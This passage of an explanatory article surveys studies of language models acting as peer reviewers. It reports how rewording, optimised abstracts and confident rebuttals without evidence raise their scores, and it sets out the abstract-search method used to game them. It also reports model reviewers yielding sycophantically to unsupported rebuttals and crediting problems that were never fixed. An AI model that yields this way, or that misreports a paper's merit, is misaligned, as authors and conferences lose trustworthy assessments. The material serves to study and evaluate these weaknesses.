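A paper's statement about AI use can also change its score. ICLR 2027 requires every submission to state how its authors used AI. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) took 150 of these submissions and changed only that statement. All six reviewing models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, gave lower ratings on average when the statement said that AI had done all the work than when it said the authors had used no AI. Statements about help with writing, code or research made no significant difference. The models could not verify any of these statements. As with confident wording, the lower ratings may have some justification if papers written entirely by AI tend to be less reliable, but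 little once the reviewer has read the results.

### Criticism that doesn't lower the score

Current models' scores differed widely in the same experiment. When the papers declared no use of AI and the models gave only a rating, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 99% of them "weak accept" or higher, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 17%. In the other study, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed almost nine in ten planted errors with a one-sentence prompt. The two studies used different papers and prompts, so they can't establish that it scores generously because it misses flaws. But together they make its favourable scores weak evidence that a paper's claims are sound.

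Earlier tests measured whether scores fall when authors claim too much. In their perturbation study, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o exaggerate the novelty and discoveries of 508 papers accepted to ICLR 2024, then review both versions. A reviewer that checked the claims should have lowered its scores. On average, the overall score fell by only 0.04 on the ten-point scale and the soundness rating by 0.02 on the four-point scale, and neither change was statistically significant. The scores alone can't show whether GPT-4o missed the new claims or noticed them but didn't penalize them.

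When GPT-4o wrote meta-reviews instead, the exaggerated versions' overall scores rose by between 0.08 and 0.47 points, depending on the prompt. Li and colleagues read this as a failure to identify overclaiming. But scores rose by almost the same amounts when the edits introduced typos or removed details of the method, so the exaggerated claims in particular can't explain the rise. One explanation they suggest is that models prefer text they wrote, and GPT-4o had made all the edits. The result is better evidence that the meta-reviewer was insensitive to the paper's quality than that overclaiming raised its scores. Dycke and Gurevych's experiment with broken reasoning gave similar evidence about reviewers.

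The clearest evidence of how reviewers' scores diverge from their criticisms comes from *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (June 2026). Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) revised the presentation of more than 500 recent preprints without changing their methods, experiments, figures, equations or numerical results. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini reviewed the papers before and after the revision. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and by at least one point in 75% of cases.

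These results come from a deliberate search for versions that the reviewer would like better. Ordinary rewriting, which the next section covers, has a much smaller effect. In a comparison on some of the papers, a single rewrite raised the two Claude models' scores by only 0.25 to 0.33 points.

In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 first gave a paper 3 out of 10 and listed six weaknesses, including that the authors had tested their measure on only two datasets. After the revision, it gave the paper a 6. The new review dropped three of the weaknesses, listing one of them as a strength instead, and softened the other three. Yet the paper still had the same two datasets and the same results, and according to Yang and colleagues, the revision had solved none of the six problems. They conclude that the reviewer treated problems as solved when the paper only appeared to have addressed them.

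Rewriting resolves some objections, such as the one to HalfLabel's overclaim, but it can't resolve the objection that two datasets are too few, which requires a third dataset. To tell these apart, a reviewer has to work out what would resolve the objection and check whether the paper contains it. In this case the model did not do this, but the case is a single paper that the researchers picked because it illustrates the problem well.

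Their wider figures include some flaws that the reviewers noticed but didn't count against the papers. A separate model compared the reviews and found that the criticism became harsher in 15.8% of the revision rounds that raised the overall score. In those rounds, the reviewers saw the weaknesses at least as clearly as before, but they described the strengths more warmly and gave them more weight. A real new strength, such as a successful experiment, can outweigh a weakness, but the researchers had added no evidence of new strengths or weaknesses to these papers.

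When a paper's weaknesses came from concrete gaps in the experiments, such as using only one dataset, its score could still rise but tended to level off between 5.0 and 5.5, below ICLR's lowest favourable score of 6.

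## Confident wording, cautious wording and the abstract

Yang and colleagues searched for revisions that raised LLM reviewers' scores and kept any change that worked, so their results can't show which kinds of wording mattered. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (August 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues varied six kinds of wording separately, each in both directions.

### Six kinds of wording

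They chose 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, 20 from each of six bands of human score, so the sample runs from clear rejections to some of the year's best papers. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each rewrote every paper in full, producing a "positive" and a "negative" version for each of six kinds of wording. Each of these 2,880 rewrites started from the original paper. Another 1,200 rewrites combined all six positive changes, bringing the collection to 4,200 manuscripts, including the originals.

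Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed the manuscripts without being told which version they had. Each used two prompts, a standard one that follows conference guidelines and a stricter one. The table shows the average change in overall score from the same reviewer's score for the original. The scale goes up to 10, and the averages cover both rewriters, all five reviewers and both prompts.

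| Kind of wording | Positive version | Change | Negative version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | Emphasises the comparisons the paper reports | +0.29 | Plays down the advantage over rivals | −0.30 |
| Novelty stance | States supported claims and novelty assertively | +0.19 | States them cautiously | −0.35 |
| Scope | Frames claims as broadly as the evidence allows | +0.14 | Ties claims to the settings tested | −0.29 |
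| Contribution structure | Signposts the contributions | +0.19 | Works them into the narrative | +0.05 |
| Technical register | Uses more formal expression | +0.14 | Uses plainer expression | +0.03 |
| Linguistic complexity | Uses more sophisticated words and sentences | +0.02 | Uses simpler ones | +0.01 |

HalfLabel could present its evidence positively by saying that the method "beats the strongest rival on both collections", or negatively by giving the same accuracies and leaving readers to compare them. It could be cautious about novelty by presenting its rule for choosing pictures as a variant of existing rules.

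Even these small changes can affect whether a paper crosses the acceptance threshold, because the reviewers evidently used the values of the older ICLR scale, where the threshold lies between 5 and 6. An average rise of 0.29 would result if 29 papers in 100 moved from 5 to 6 and the rest kept their scores. The share of reviews scoring 6 or higher was 13 percentage points greater for the positive version of the evidence than for the negative one. The gap was 12 points for novelty and 9 for scope.

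The last row of the table is almost a control. Both versions involved rewriting the whole paper, yet the average score barely moved, so neither rewriting in itself nor a fancier vocabulary helps or hurts much. Wang and colleagues warn that LLM reviewers may mistake dense jargon and complicated mathematics for rigour. This experiment didn't add irrelevant equations, so it can't settle the matter, but it gives little support to the idea that long words alone raise the scores these models give.

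Novelty and evidence framing affected the contribution and soundness ratings more than the presentation rating. Narrowing the scope mainly lowered contribution. Among papers that first scored 6 under the strict prompt, it lowered the contribution rating by 0.14 on its four-point scale and the soundness rating by only 0.01. A careful reviewer might also lower the contribution rating, but would give the narrower claim some credit for soundness.

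### Differences between reviewers

The averages hide considerable disagreement. The next table covers only the standard prompt and the rewrites by Opus 4.8.

| Reviewer | Average score of originals | Evidence emphasised | Novelty stated assertively | Novelty stated cautiously |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 7.72 | +0.23 | +0.10 | −0.48 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 6.88 | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.47 |
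| GPT-5 mini | 6.29 | +0.67 | +0.38 | −0.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.38 | +0.22 | +0.10 | −0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.20 | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.50 |

Every model scored the assertive version above the cautious one, but not all of them scored it above the original. GPT-5 mini raised its score for the assertive version almost as much as it lowered its score for the cautious one. Claude Sonnet 5 scored the cautious version much lower than the original and the assertive version no higher.

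The scale may explain part of this. Gemini gave 104 of the 120 originals an 8, so better wording could raise those scores only to a 10, while worse wording could lower them much further. That can't explain Sonnet 5's results, because it gave an 8 to just two of the originals.

GPT-5.5, the larger of the two OpenAI reviewers, showed the smallest gap between assertive and cautious novelty claims. This single comparison is not enough to conclude that stronger models are less affected by wording. Three of the five reviewers are small, cheap models of the sort a conference with 25,000 submissions might well choose.

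### Low scores rise and high scores fall

The reviewer's first score strongly predicted whether the second would be higher or lower. When the rewriters emphasised the evidence, papers that had first scored between 1 and 3 gained an average of 1.05 points under the standard prompt, and papers that had first scored 8 or more lost an average of 0.19.

This doesn't show that weak papers benefit most from better wording. A model can give the same paper different scores on two readings, and many papers with unusually high first scores were lucky. Scores like these tend to fall on a second reading even if the text hasn't changed. Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this effect, called regression to the mean, may account for part of the pattern.

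GPT-5 mini, for example, scored 26 of the 120 original papers at 8. Those 26 lost an average of 0.69 points when GPT-5.5 rewrote them with more sophisticated vocabulary, and 1.08 points when it used simpler vocabulary. But across all 120 papers, each edit changed GPT-5 mini's average score by less than 0.1 points, so most of the loss among the 26 has little to do with vocabulary.

Comparing the two opposite versions of each paper largely avoids this problem, since both start from the same lucky original score. For the same 26 papers, the version with assertive novelty claims lost 0.77 points and the cautious version lost 1.81. The gap of about one point is a better estimate of the wording's effect.

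The human reviewers' scores, by contrast, didn't predict how sensitive a paper would be to wording.

### All the changes at once

An author who wanted a higher score would probably combine several kinds of wording, and the gain from doing so depended on which model made the changes. When Opus 4.8 made all six positive changes together, scores rose by an average of 0.29 under the standard prompt and 0.46 under the strict one, and the average rose for every reviewer. When GPT-5.5 followed the same instructions, the gains were only 0.02 and 0.05.

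A preference for a model's own prose doesn't obviously explain this. Under the standard prompt, GPT-5.5 scored its own combined rewrites slightly lower than the originals and Opus 4.8's slightly higher than the originals.

A second rewriting pass by Opus 4.8 raised the gains slightly, to 0.41 and 0.62, and a third added hardly anything. The second pass worked no better when the rewriter was first shown a review of the paper.

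*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reported a gain of similar size in May 2026. Automated rewriting of 60 papers, with no new experiments, raised their scores by an average of 0.45 points.### A stricter prompt

An obvious remedy is to tell the model not to be swayed by wording. The strict prompt did this by requiring concrete evidence for high ratings and telling the model not to reward presentation unless the presentation changed the scientific assessment.

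The average score for the rewritten papers fell by 1.36 points, from 6.30 to 4.93, but the order of the papers stayed much the same. The average rank correlation between the two prompts was 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order.

The strict prompt made the models harsher but did not consistently reduce their sensitivity to wording. For evidence framing, the gap between the positive and negative versions was 0.46 points under the standard prompt and 0.72 under the strict one. The gap rose from 0.47 to 0.61 for novelty and barely changed for scope, from 0.42 to 0.43. Results varied somewhat between reviewers, so these averages are not enough to conclude that strictness makes the problem worse.

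The larger gap for evidence framing may have a fairly innocent explanation. A reviewer that needs concrete evidence to give a high rating will probably find it more easily in a paper that points it out. That would still be unfortunate for authors who present the same numbers in a table with less comment.

The prompt also changed how many reviews reached the threshold score of 6. About 74% of the original papers' reviews did so under the standard prompt, compared with 31.5% under the strict one. Opus 4.8's combined rewrites raised the share by 6.5 percentage points under the standard prompt and by 11.2 under the strict one. A conference that made its LLM reviewer stricter could therefore get more verdicts that depend on wording.

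### Does caution cost more than boldness earns?

In the rhetoric study, cautious novelty claims lost nearly twice as much as assertive ones gained, and claims of narrow scope lost about twice as much as claims of broad scope gained. The loss and the gain from evidence framing were almost equal.

Wang and colleagues had already tested something similar on 100 papers from ICLR 2025, with equal numbers of rejected papers, posters, spotlights and talks. They rephrased each paper's key claims to make cautious, neutral and bold versions. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 then scored these and the originals on a scale from 0 to 10.

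| Version compared with the original | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | −0.52 | −0.26 |
| Neutral | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| Bold | −0.10 | −0.24 |

The cautious versions lost 0.39 points on average. Wang and colleagues describe the bold versions' scores as nearly identical to the originals' and conclude that the models penalise expressions of uncertainty but do not reward confidence. That fits Gemini 2.5 reasonably well but GPT-5.1 poorly, since GPT-5.1 deducted almost as much for boldness as for caution. Both deductions were statistically significant, while its change for the neutral version was not. GPT-5.1 seems to have marked down wording that was either more or less confident than the original.

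The two experiments agree about cautious wording but differ about bold wording. One possible reason is that the bold versions in the earlier experiment went beyond the evidence, in which case a slightly lower score was appropriate. Li, Wang and colleagues told their rewriters to be assertive only about claims that the paper supported. The experiments also used different reviewing models, though the results for Claude Sonnet 5 show that even a newer model may not raise its score for bold wording.

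Wang and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they left the paper unchanged and added one sentence to the prompt about where it came from. Papers described as coming from a world-leading laboratory gained an average of 0.25 points, and papers described as coming from a lesser-known institution lost 0.72. So the asymmetry may not be specific to cautious language, and these models may take points off more readily than they add them.

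According to Li, Wang and colleagues, earlier research outside peer review also found that language models acting as judges can score an answer lower for expressing uncertainty, even when it is equally correct. In those cases the lower score did not reflect a difference in correctness, though wording can be a useful clue when nobody can check the answer.

In practice, an author chooses between a cautious draft and a bold one. The bold draft scored about 0.54 points higher for novelty claims in the rhetoric study and 0.22 points higher in the earlier test, although in the earlier test it scored no higher than the original.

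### Did the rewrites preserve the content?

These conclusions depend on the rewrites not having changed the science. Li, Wang and colleagues instructed their models to preserve the methods, settings, reported values, findings and limits of the evidence. They also automatically checked the citations, labels, links to figures, code and many of the mathematical expressions, and discarded rewrites that failed if the models couldn't repair them.

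Those checks would catch a missing equation but not a sentence whose meaning had changed. The rewriters could alter captions, tables and the interpretation of results. Li, Wang and colleagues deliberately did not require each sentence to keep its exact meaning, because they wanted to cover as many ways of presenting a paper as possible.

Some of the changes also alter the claim by design. If HalfLabel replaces "any kind of image" with "the two collections we tested", the experiments stay the same but the paper claims less. It would be odd if a reviewer ignored this completely. The results for scope and novelty therefore reflect both the wording and how much the authors claim.

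Evidence framing comes closer to a clean test. Both versions show the comparison between HalfLabel and its rival in the results table, so a reviewer who reads the table properly can work out the advantage. The version that makes the comparison harder to find is somewhat less clear, but that should mostly lower its presentation score, and the larger effects were on soundness and contribution.

The six kinds of wording also overlap. A rewrite that plays down a method's advantage will probably sound less confident about its novelty too, so we can't add up the effects as though the kinds were separate.

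### Changing only the abstract

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, avoided most of these problems by changing only the abstract, which made up about 3.5% of the text in the conference papers they studied. Their main experiment covered 80 rejected papers, 40 human-written ones from ICLR 2025 and 40 AI-written ones from Agents4Science.

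They tried three kinds of new abstract. One kept the original meaning as exactly as possible, one was written from scratch using a summary of the paper, and one made stronger claims. For each kind, a program generated several candidates, had an LLM reviewer score the paper with each one, and used the best as the starting point for the next round. It usually tried about 20 abstracts per paper, which took around five minutes and cost about a dollar.

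They collected eight reviews with the original abstract and eight with the chosen one. They counted a success when the average score rose and a one-sided statistical test found the rise significant at the 5% level. They succeeded with about 38% of papers when they took the best of the three kinds of abstract for each paper. The average gain among these successful papers was 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini.

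Those gains come only from the successes, so they overstate the effect on a typical paper. Selecting statistically significant results also tends to exaggerate them, since a paper is more likely to qualify if its reviews were favorable by chance.

The 38% success rate is harder to dismiss as chance. If the abstracts had no effect, each test would give a false success at most about 5% of the time, and the best of three would do so at most about 15% of the time. The study also reports that average scores rose for more than 60% of papers, regardless of statistical significance. This means little, because an average of eight new reviews would rise about half the time by chance, and more often when the best of three is chosen.

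Li, Zhang and colleagues checked whether the new abstracts only exploited the quirks of one reviewer. They repeated the reviews with other models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and with prompts that gave more guidance or none. Fewer abstracts succeeded under these conditions, but those that did gained about as much as before, so an author wouldn't need to know exactly which model a conference used.

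The results for journals were weaker. On 20 medical papers from *Nature Communications*, the fresh abstracts succeeded for 20% of papers with Gemini 3 Flash, with an average gain of 0.66. With GPT-5.4 Mini, they succeeded for one paper (5%), about what the test would produce by chance.

The fresh abstracts worked best overall, better than those with stronger claims. This is weak evidence against the view that LLM reviewers simply reward boasting. However, the overclaiming was mild, since the rewriter had instructions to strengthen the framing while keeping the technical claims and any necessary caution. The experiment can't show how reviewers would respond to a wildly exaggerated abstract.

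A rewritten abstract might also help the reviewer understand the paper, which would justify a higher presentation rating. But among the successful rewrites, the ratings for soundness and contribution rose more than the rating for presentation. For example, Gemini 3 Flash gave a paper 3 out of 10 with its original abstract and 6 with a version meant to have the same meaning. It also listed fewer weaknesses and gave a higher soundness rating, although the experiments were the same.

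Li, Zhang and colleagues also report that the new abstracts were no more fluent than the old ones, as measured by how well an older language model could predict the text. This result is hard to interpret because the formula printed in the paper gives higher fluency scores to less predictable text.

### Spin in medical abstracts

Medical researchers have studied the same problem in human readers for years. They call reporting *spin* when it makes a treatment look more beneficial than the results warrant. In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results of Randomized Controlled Trials in the Field of Cancer* (2014), Boutron, Altman and colleagues randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read an abstract with spin or a version without it. The trials behind the abstracts found no significant benefit on their main outcome. Clinicians who read the version with spin rated the treatment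 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10.

People are susceptible too, by an amount similar to some of the effects on LLM reviewers. But the clinicians saw only the abstract, while the LLM reviewers had the whole paper and could have checked the abstract against it. The clinicians also rated the trials with spin as *less* rigorous, by 0.59 points, whereas successful rewording in the abstract-only experiment raised the models' soundness ratings.

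*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) put 22 language models through a similar test and found them more susceptible to spin than the human readers had been. The models could generally recognise spin when asked about it, and suitable prompts reduced its influence. That last finding is more hopeful than the strict prompt's result in the rhetoric study, but interpreting a trial's abstract is a much narrower task than reviewing a full paper.

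### Is this anchoring?

The abstract-only results of Li, Zhang and colleagues show that the abstract has influence, but not that its influence depends on coming first. They therefore don't establish anchoring, in which the model forms a good impression at the start and then reads the rest too kindly. Wang and colleagues suggest that a persuasive abstract could work this way, but none of their experiments changed the abstract alone.

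A reviewer that gives some weight to every favourable statement in HalfLabel, wherever it appears, would score the paper higher if its abstract were more persuasive. The score would rise just as much if the abstract came after the conclusion, so this reviewer takes claims at face value but isn't anchored by a first impression. The weaker results for journal papers don't help decide between face-value reading and anchoring. Their abstracts made up only about 1.5% of the text, so they would matter less to this kind of reviewer, but a first impression might also fade over a longer paper.

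Varying the reading order would distinguish between the explanations. An experimenter could give HalfLabel to the model with either its original abstract or a more persuasive one, and place that abstract at the start or the end. The scores below are invented.

| | Abstract at the start | Abstract at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| More persuasive abstract | 5.4 | 5.0 |
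| Effect of the new abstract | +0.6 | +0.2 |

Here the new abstract adds 0.4 points more when it comes first, which would be evidence of anchoring. If it added 0.6 in both places, the abstract would influence the reviewer without anchoring it. The experimenter would need several reviews per version, since a chance variation of one point could hide a difference of 0.4. Moving another passage of the same length would also be sensible, in case the model gives more weight to whatever it reads last.

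Another test is to withhold the abstract at first. The model could score the body of the paper alone, then read the abstract and score the paper again. If its final score is lower than when it reads the persuasive abstract first, the order has made a difference. But a model may stick to a score it has already given, so a fair comparison would ask for two scores whichever part the model reads first.

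The order of sections in the review form might also matter. A model that writes its summary before its scores may repeat the abstract's account of the paper and then give scores that fit the summary. An experimenter could test this by asking for scores without a summary and checking whether the abstract's effect shrinks.

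## Changing the verdict after the authors object

After reading the review, HalfLabel's authors know which objections they must overcome to raise their score. They can reply with results on X-rays or simply insist that the reviewer is wrong.

### Confident replies without evidence

Wang and colleagues tested confident rebuttals that offered no new evidence, using the same 100 ICLR 2025 papers as in their test of cautious and bold wording. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 first reviewed each paper. A program then generated such a rebuttal to each model's criticisms, and the model scored the paper again from 0 to 10.

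Gemini 2.5 raised its scores by an average of 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.48) and GPT-5.1 by 0.65 (0.58 to 0.71), and neither model lowered any score. These gains were larger than those from anything else the researchers tried, including bolder claims and a prompt attributing the paper to a world-leading laboratory. Papers that ICLR had rejected gained about as much as papers it had chosen for talks.

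The share of papers that gained is less clear, because the article's text gives 81% while a figure caption gives 89% of cases. The average gain across both models was 0.53 points, so by either count the papers that gained typically rose by only about 0.6 points. ICLR's form doesn't allow such small steps, so these averages don't show how many papers would have crossed the acceptance threshold.

Wang and colleagues report no control in which the model took a second look at the paper without a reply to read. Random variation can't explain the result, since it would have lowered some scores. But a request for a new score may suggest that the old one was too low, so a model might raise its score whenever someone asks it to reconsider, whatever the reply contains. The 0.42 and 0.65 would then measure the effect of a second round, and confident contradiction might add nothing.

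If a second round adds half a point to every paper, the ranking stays the same and a conference can adjust its cutoff. But if only assertive authors gain the half point, they move ahead of authors who concede that a criticism is fair.

Wang and colleagues also report no comparison with sound rebuttals, so their experiment can't show whether the reviewer gives evidence more weight than insistence. Suppose HalfLabel gains half a point from an empty reply. If it would gain two points from good results on X-rays, the reviewer raises scores too easily but still gives evidence more weight. If it would gain the same half point from the X-rays, the content of the reply makes no difference. The experiment does show that two models raised their scores after replies that gave them no reason to.

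Even then, some of the higher scores could have been deserved. A model that misread a results table might read it correctly the second time and raise the score for a good reason, even though the rebuttal didn't help. But Wang and colleagues found no difference between the gains of strong and weak papers. If corrected misreadings were the main explanation, strong papers should have gained more, because criticisms of them are more likely to be mistaken.

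### Rebuttals that made verdicts less accurate

If reviewers change their minds for good reasons, their verdicts should generally become more accurate. *ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) compared verdicts with and without a rebuttal on 1,963 submissions to ICLR 2025. Its reviewers all ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, but had different personas. The "theorist" emphasised formal arguments, the "empiricist" experiments, and the "pedagogical" reviewer clear explanation.

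Another model played the author. It read the paper, the reviews and a summary of related work, and wrote a rebuttal to the most severe criticisms. Each reviewer could then respond once. The researchers compared the recommendations with ICLR's actual decisions, using a measure called the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For acceptances, precision is the share of the reviewer's recommended papers that ICLR accepted, and recall is the share of ICLR's accepted papers that the reviewer recommended. Sahu and colleagues calculated F1 separately for acceptances and rejections, then averaged the two scores. Perfect agreement with ICLR would give 100.

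F1 fell after the rebuttal for all three personas in the comparison. The table shows the version in which the reviewers also received the summary of related work.

| Persona | F1, no rebuttal | F1, after rebuttal | Accepted papers it accepted (inferred) | Rejected papers it rejected (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorist | 71.9 | 63.6 | 76.0% → 88.0% | 68.4% → 44.5% |
| Pedagogical | 68.2 | 63.0 | 48.7% → 76.3% | 88.8% → 49.8% |
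| Empiricist | 70.7 | 60.4 | 45.4% → 73.5% | 87.1% → 48.5% |

The headings of the last two columns are inferred. Sahu and colleagues label these figures FPR and FNR, which normally stand for false positive rate and false negative rate. But if the theorist's 76.0% and 68.4% were error rates, the theorist would have been right about only 27% of the papers, whereas Sahu and colleagues report an accuracy of 71.9%. Treating the figures as shares of correct verdicts gives the reported accuracy, reproduces the theorist's F1 scores to within a few tenths of a point, and fits the researchers' remark that wrongful acceptances increased after the rebuttal.

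The empiricist's starting F1 of 70.7 is also doubtful, because the same paper's main results list it as 65.3. The lower figure fits the inferred shares better and would make the drop about 5 points instead of 10.

The theorist's results are easier to follow as numbers of papers. The sample had 893 papers that ICLR accepted and 1,070 that it rejected.

| Papers the theorist recommended accepting | ICLR accepted | ICLR rejected |
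|---|---|---|
| No rebuttal | 679 | 338 |
| After rebuttal | 786 | 594 |
| Increase | 107 | 256 |

With the rebuttal, the theorist accepted 363 more papers, 256 of which ICLR had rejected. The theorist's accuracy fell from about 72% to 64%. At a conference that accepted 32% of its submissions, the same error rates would lower accuracy from about 71% to 58%, because more of the submissions would be weak.

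The rebuttals did carry some information, though. Without them, the theorist rejected 214 papers that ICLR accepted and correctly rejected 732 others. The rebuttals reduced the wrong rejections by half and the correct ones by 35%. For the other two personas, the reductions were a little over half and 44%. So the reviewers were somewhat more likely to reverse a rejection when it was wrong. But they had made so many more correct rejections that the rebuttals still overturned more correct ones than wrong ones.

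Sahu and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be responsible, but some of the changes may have been warranted. The model playing the author was told to clear up misunderstandings and cite either the reviews or the literature, so its rebuttals could well have contained sound points. It could also propose revisions, such as releasing code or adding an ablation, though it could only promise them.

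ICLR's decisions are also an imperfect standard because the conference made them after the real authors had replied and revised their papers. Lu (2026), in *From peer review nuances to best practices*, points out that later revisions of ICLR papers can overwrite the first drafts, and lists ReviewerToo among the studies that don't specify which version of the papers they used. If ReviewerToo's reviewers read revised papers, the model playing the author could have cited experiments that the real authors had added in response to human reviews.

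But neither problem easily explains why the verdicts became less accurate. If the rebuttals had mostly corrected misreadings, agreement with ICLR should have improved. A separate model that compared the quality of the written reviews also ranked all three personas lower after the rebuttal stage. As in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, though, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reply from the effect of a second look.

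### Replies with the answers removed

In their perturbation study of 508 accepted ICLR 2024 papers, Li and colleagues made the rebuttals worse. GPT-4o edited the authors' replies to make them hostile, add typos and poor formatting, or leave out the substantive answers to major concerns. It then wrote a meta-review from the paper, the reviews and the altered rebuttal.

When the authors' answers were missing, the meta-reviewer's average score rose by 0.09 to 0.15 points on a scale from 1 to 10, depending on the prompt. A meta-reviewer that took the answers into account should have lowered its score. Hostile replies raised the average by 0.07 to 0.17 points, and badly presented ones by 0.08 to 0.16.

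This doesn't mean that authors should be rude. Almost every edit in the study raised the meta-reviewer's scores, even those that added false criticisms to the reviews. GPT-4o may prefer its own text, which could have hidden a small penalty for missing answers.

GPT-4o made all the edits, so it helps to compare them with one another. For each prompt, removing the answers raised the score by about as much as adding typos did. If the answers had affected the score much, removing them should have raised it clearly less than adding typos did. In one example, the meta-reviewer noticed that the rebuttal was incomplete but did not lower its score, much like the LLM reviewers that criticise a paper and then recommend it anyway.

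The reviewers' verdicts could affect the meta-reviewer's score far more than the authors' replies do. When the researchers changed a favourable review's conclusion to a strong reject, the meta-review's score fell by 1.65 points with one prompt, 0.58 with another and only 0.01 with the third. Authors facing such a meta-reviewer would probably gain more by getting a reviewer to change their score than by trying to sway the meta-reviewer directly.

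### A simulation in which rebuttals seemed to matter little

An earlier experiment appears to contradict the idea that LLM reviewers give way to authors. *AgentReview* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) simulated the whole review process for 523 ICLR papers from 2020 to 2023, with language models as reviewers, authors and area chairs. Three reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 10, then read the authors' rebuttals, discussed the paper with the area chair and updated their scores.

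In the standard version, the average score rose only from 5.053 to 5.110. Leaving out the rebuttals didn't change the final decision for 86% of papers. The researchers suggest anchoring as an explanation. But a small change is a sign of anchoring only if the rebuttals justified a larger one, and these results don't show that they did.

Another difference is that the simulated authors' task included acknowledging valid criticisms, whereas the confident rebuttals in Wang and colleagues' experiment contradicted the reviewer. A reviewer has little reason to raise a score when the authors agree that the paper has a problem.

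The reviewers' discussion may have mattered too. Their scores moved closer together, with the average standard deviation falling from 0.224 to 0.163, so a reviewer may have followed the others instead of yielding to the authors.

The stable decisions are weaker evidence than they seem, because the simulated area chairs accepted a fixed 32% of papers. If every rebuttal had raised its paper's score by half a point, the ranking and the decisions would have stayed the same. The general rise that Wang and colleagues found is therefore compatible with these decisions, but it still conflicts with the tiny change in the average score.

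Agreement of 86% is also not especially high when only a third of papers are accepted. If the area chairs accept 32% of papers with rebuttals and 32% without them, and the two sets of decisions differ on 14% of all papers, then more than a fifth of the papers accepted with rebuttals are rejected without them. Some of these changes are probably due to chance differences between runs, but they would matter a great deal to the authors affected.

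In *Modeling LLM Agent Reviewer Dynamics in Elo-Ranked Review System*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) nevertheless left rebuttals out of their simulation, partly because Jin and colleagues had found that rebuttals played a limited role. This simplification is reasonable for their aim of studying how reviewers influence one another, but the finding would be a poor reason to leave out rebuttals when testing whether authors can sway an LLM reviewer.

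### Models that object to sound methods

A more recent study, *Beyond Sycophancy* (Furtmann and Gerard, 2026), tested whether models approve of bad research methods when the user sounds confident. Its result also suggests that models do not agree easily. The preprint, submitted to a journal in August 2026, has not yet passed peer review.

One study used ten short descriptions of clinical research methods, each with one major flaw, and a corrected version of each. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic assessed all 20 descriptions five times under each combination of seven prompt framings and three stated levels of user expertise, giving 4,200 responses. In the 2,100 responses to flawed descriptions, the models judged the methods sound only three times. Claims of confidence or authority did not make them endorse flawed methods more often.

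The models were much worse at recognising sound methods. OpenAI's recommended a major revision in 48.8% of the responses to corrected descriptions, and Anthropic's in 14.5%. The prompt's framing made no significant difference overall. But the models demanded unnecessary revisions more often when the user sounded very confident or invoked authority than when the prompt was neutral, so confidence may have made them slightly more critical.

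This is good evidence against the view that current models accept anything a confident user tells them. It doesn't show how they respond to rebuttals, because each model made a single assessment and had no earlier verdict to keep or change. A model might spot HalfLabel's missing X-rays every time and still drop the objection once the authors contradict it. The descriptions were also short and contained only one main flaw, so the models had much less to check than in a full paper.

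An author whose methods are sound would be right to object to the unnecessary demands for revision, and a reviewer who withdrew them after checking would be correcting a mistake. False alarms also occurred in reviews of full papers, as the audit with planted errors found for complaints about mathematics. An LLM reviewer that never withdrew a complaint would leave all these mistakes uncorrected.

### How often people change their scores

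Human reviewers usually keep their scores after a rebuttal. Kargaran and colleagues archived ICLR's scores when the reviews came out and compared them with the scores after the discussion.

| | ICLR 2024 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with both scores | 26,878 | 46,353 |
| Unchanged | 81% | 75% |
| Raised | 17% | 23% |
| Lowered | 1% | 1% |
| Average of all scores | 4.86 → 5.14 | 4.78 → 5.15 |
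| Average of the scores that rose | 4.58 → 6.30 | 4.64 → 6.34 |

When people raised a score, they raised it by about 1.7 points on average, partly because of the gaps in the older ICLR scale. The most common change was from 5 to 6, which crosses the acceptance threshold, followed by 6 to 8 and 3 to 5. These changes pushed out nearly 20% of the papers that were in the top 30% before the rebuttal, which is close to the turnover in the simulation by Jin and colleagues.

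The share of scores that reviewers change varies widely at other conferences. Liu and colleagues report that reviewers changed 9.8% of scores at NeurIPS 2016 and 13% at ACL 2018, a conference on language processing. Lu found that 29.7% of overall scores changed in 3,006 reviews from EMNLP 2025. Most of these changes were of half a point, the smallest step on the conference's 1-to-5 scale, and about two thirds of the half-point changes were at boundaries that could affect the recommendation. Lu's data probably contain few rejected papers, because they link first drafts to the final versions that authors prepare after acceptance. That would make the figure hard to compare with ICLR's.

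Human reviewers sometimes change their scores for reasons other than the authors' evidence. Kargaran and colleagues found that a reviewer's initial score and the other reviewers' scores best predicted a change. Disagreement between reviewers fell by 9% to 10% after the rebuttal. Many changes, mostly increases, came within an hour of the reviews' release. Authors had hardly had time to reply, so these reviewers were probably reacting to one another.

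The content of the reply also seems to matter. Rebuttals that clarified a point with evidence were more likely to precede a higher score than vague or generic defences. This is only a correlation, and authors with good evidence may also have written better papers.

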